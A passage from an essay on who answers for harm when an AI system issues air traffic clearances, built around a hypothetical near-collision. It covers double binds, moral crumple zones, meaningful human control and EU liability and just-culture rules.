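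The first aircraft climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, so after 60 seconds it will pass 35,000 feet and be less than 1,000 feet below the other. The two will come within 5 miles of each other at about that time. The controller needs 8 seconds to tell the crew to stop the climb, and the crew needs 12 seconds to respond and level off. To keep the aircraft separated, she has to start speaking within 60 − 8 − 12 = 40 seconds.

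For the first 35 seconds, the controller is guiding one of her own flights around a thunderstorm. She notices the climb after 50 seconds and spends another 20 working out whether the AI had a reason for it before she speaks. TCAS intervenes and the aircraft miss each other, but a passenger standing in the aisle breaks an ankle.

David Woods, an engineer who studies how people and machines work together, would recognize the controller's position as a responsibility-authority double bind. *Behind Human Error*, which he co-wrote, uses the term for situations in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to bring it about. The controller had formal authority over the climbing aircraft, so the term fits only if authority includes a usable chance to exercise it. She also had no say over the update or how many flights the AI worked. Her choice after 50 seconds was part of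 the double bind, because stopping the climb at once might have undone a sound solution to a conflict she had not seen, and others could have blamed her for that too.

The idea is most useful before an accident, because it points to a mismatch that a designer can correct. If the system had displayed the clearance for 30 seconds before sending it, the controller would have had 70 seconds to intervene instead of 40. Working at the same pace, she would have intervened just in time.

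Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how, after an accident, people assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over the automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

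Here, the log would show that the bad clearance was on the controller's screen for 50 seconds before she noticed it. An inquiry that looked only at the log would probably conclude that she had failed to monitor the traffic. It would probably also treat the update, the unmarked clearance and the division of 21 flights as background, although she had no control over any of these three factors.

But sometimes an operator does deserve blame. If she had spent those 35 seconds reading messages on her phone, much of the fault would be hers. To distinguish the cases, investigators can use what safety specialists call a substitution test and ask whether an equally qualified person would have done the same. They could have ten of her colleagues work the same traffic in a simulator, including the call about the thunderstorm. If eight of them also spoke too late, the design would be the better explanation,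 but if only one did, her own conduct would deserve a closer look. The test would be somewhat unfair to her, because her colleagues would be more alert than on an ordinary shift.

Courts can also hold managers responsible. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic provider over the Überlingen collision. The controller could not stand trial because a bereaved father had killed him.

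In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for people to be properly in control of such a system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

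The AI failed to track a basic fact, the route of the other aircraft. The controller is part of the arrangement and could have corrected the AI, so one error does not prove that the arrangement lacks meaningful control. But the arrangement depends on her to correct such errors, and 40 seconds may usually be too little time to do so.

Tracing gives a less obvious result. The controller knew she was accountable but did not know the update had a fault. A software engineer may have understood the system well but never regarded herself as answerable for traffic over Europe. Neither satisfies the condition alone. The best candidate is a manager at the provider who saw the test results, approved the update and knew that this approval carried responsibility for the traffic. If no such person existed, the provider had put the AI into service without meaningful human control, regardless of the buttons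 available to the controller.

This standard differs greatly from final authority, because a system with no override could meet both conditions if it responded to the right facts and reasons and if informed people had accepted responsibility for it. That makes it useful for Level 3 but somewhat too permissive to protect passengers, because tracing an outcome to a responsible manager does not stop an aircraft from climbing. The standard does give providers the practical task of naming that manager before the system enters service.

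### What each party would answer for in Europe

No EU law specifically covers liability for an AI's clearance, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned its proposed AI liability directive. The outcome would depend on national criminal and civil law, general product liability law and aviation's rules on just culture. An injured passenger would normally claim first against the airline, under the Montreal Convention on international air travel. The airline could then try to recover the money from other parties.

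| Party | What it could face | What would probably decide the case |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Prosecution for negligence, or discipline at work | What a competent colleague with the same training would have done |
| Provider | Compensation claims, and in some countries charges against managers | Its safety assessment, staffing, training and traffic limits |
| Manufacturer | A product liability claim, and contract claims from the provider | Whether the system was as safe as people were entitled to expect |

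Criminal law is usually the greater danger for the controller, because in many countries her employer or the state would pay any damages. She has some protection under just culture, which Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, on reporting safety occurrences, defines as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Her employer may not penalize her for an honest mistake that she or a colleague reports. States must also not bring proceedings over inadvertent infringements that they learn of only through such a report.

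The restraint on proceedings does not override national criminal law, and a prosecutor could learn about a passenger's broken ankle from the passenger. But gross negligence would be hard to show, because the controller was busy keeping another aircraft out of a storm.

AI also makes the standard uncertain. According to IFATCA, controllers currently receive no formal training in AI, so it is unclear what oversight would be "commensurate" with their training. A controller who has supervised an AI for three years may also have lost some of the skill that colleagues once expected. IFATCA therefore wants the aviation community to redefine terms such as "honest error" and "gross negligence". Drawing on earlier work by Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues, it also asks for an expected level of performance for each task. Setting these levels would help most, because a provider that had documented that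 its controllers catch only three in ten such errors within 40 seconds could hardly call one miss negligent.

The provider would have more to explain. EASA notes that European rules require it to assess whether the service will remain safe when it changes its equipment, software, procedures or staffing. The update and the decision to give the AI most of the sector's traffic were both such changes. The provider would have to show that its assessment covered the case of a controller talking to one flight while the AI misdirected another. It could not rely on the controller's duty to monitor if it had never checked that she could fulfill that duty.

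The manufacturer's liability depends partly on when the product reached the market or entered service. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies if that happens after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older products. The new directive treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects caused by updates under their control. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The passenger's ankle injury would count as damage, but damage to an aircraft used only for business would not be covered, so an airline would need another legal basis to claim for repairs.

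Under both directives, someone else's omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, even if it contributed to the damage. This weakens the defense that the system was safe as long as a controller supervised it. The manufacturer may still recover part of the money from the provider under national law. It could also argue that the controller's check made the product as a whole acceptably safe, but it would then need evidence that the check works.

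EASA's classification could influence these cases even though the agency does not decide liability. A court deciding what a careful controller should have done would look at her procedures, which would reflect the system's approved concept of operations. If that document required her to monitor every automated flight, she would find it harder to defend herself, even if the requirement was unrealistic. Controllers therefore have good reason to insist that providers remove duties nobody can perform.

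### Accountability as an incentive

The main argument for keeping the controller fully accountable is that people pay more attention when they have to answer for the result. Some evidence supports this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that participants made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The effect did not clearly carry over to the pilots whom Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested, perhaps because professionals already feel so accountable that telling them they are adds little.

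The kind of accountability also matters. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think most carefully when they expect to justify how they reached a decision, rather than just the outcome, to an audience interested in accuracy. A controller who has to explain how she divides her attention between her own flights and the AI's might therefore monitor better. The threat of prosecution after a collision may help less, because it concerns the outcome and she may expect never to face it.

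In the 40-second incident, the controller would have responded too late even if she had noticed the climb the moment her radio call ended. She would have needed 20 seconds to understand it and would have spoken after 55 seconds. She could have met the deadline only by interrupting the call or monitoring the AI's flight during it. Accountability can't give a controller more time to respond, though it can make her use the time she has.

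Punishing controllers for missing an AI's errors can also make the system harder to improve, because a controller who expects punishment has a reason not to report the errors that nobody else saw. When errors are rare, each report is valuable because it may reveal a fault that will recur in another sector. Just-culture rules exist largely to encourage such reports.

The other argument is that safety depends on a clear chain of command. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport and emphasizes the value of the pilot's independent decisions in unpredictable conditions. Similarly, a controller who is accountable for the traffic can more easily refuse when a manager wants more flights in a sector than she thinks she can supervise. If a vendor, a provider and a regulator shared that responsibility, each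 might leave the difficult decision to someone else.

There is good reason to have one person in command of each flight at any moment, but that person need not carry all the liability afterward. The TCAS rule separates command from liability, and a Level 2B system could do the same by showing on the screen who is directing each flight. The controller would answer for her own clearances, for how she monitored other clearances and for what she did once she noticed a problem. The provider would answer for errors that its trials showed she was unlikely to catch, which would give it a financial reason to run those trials.
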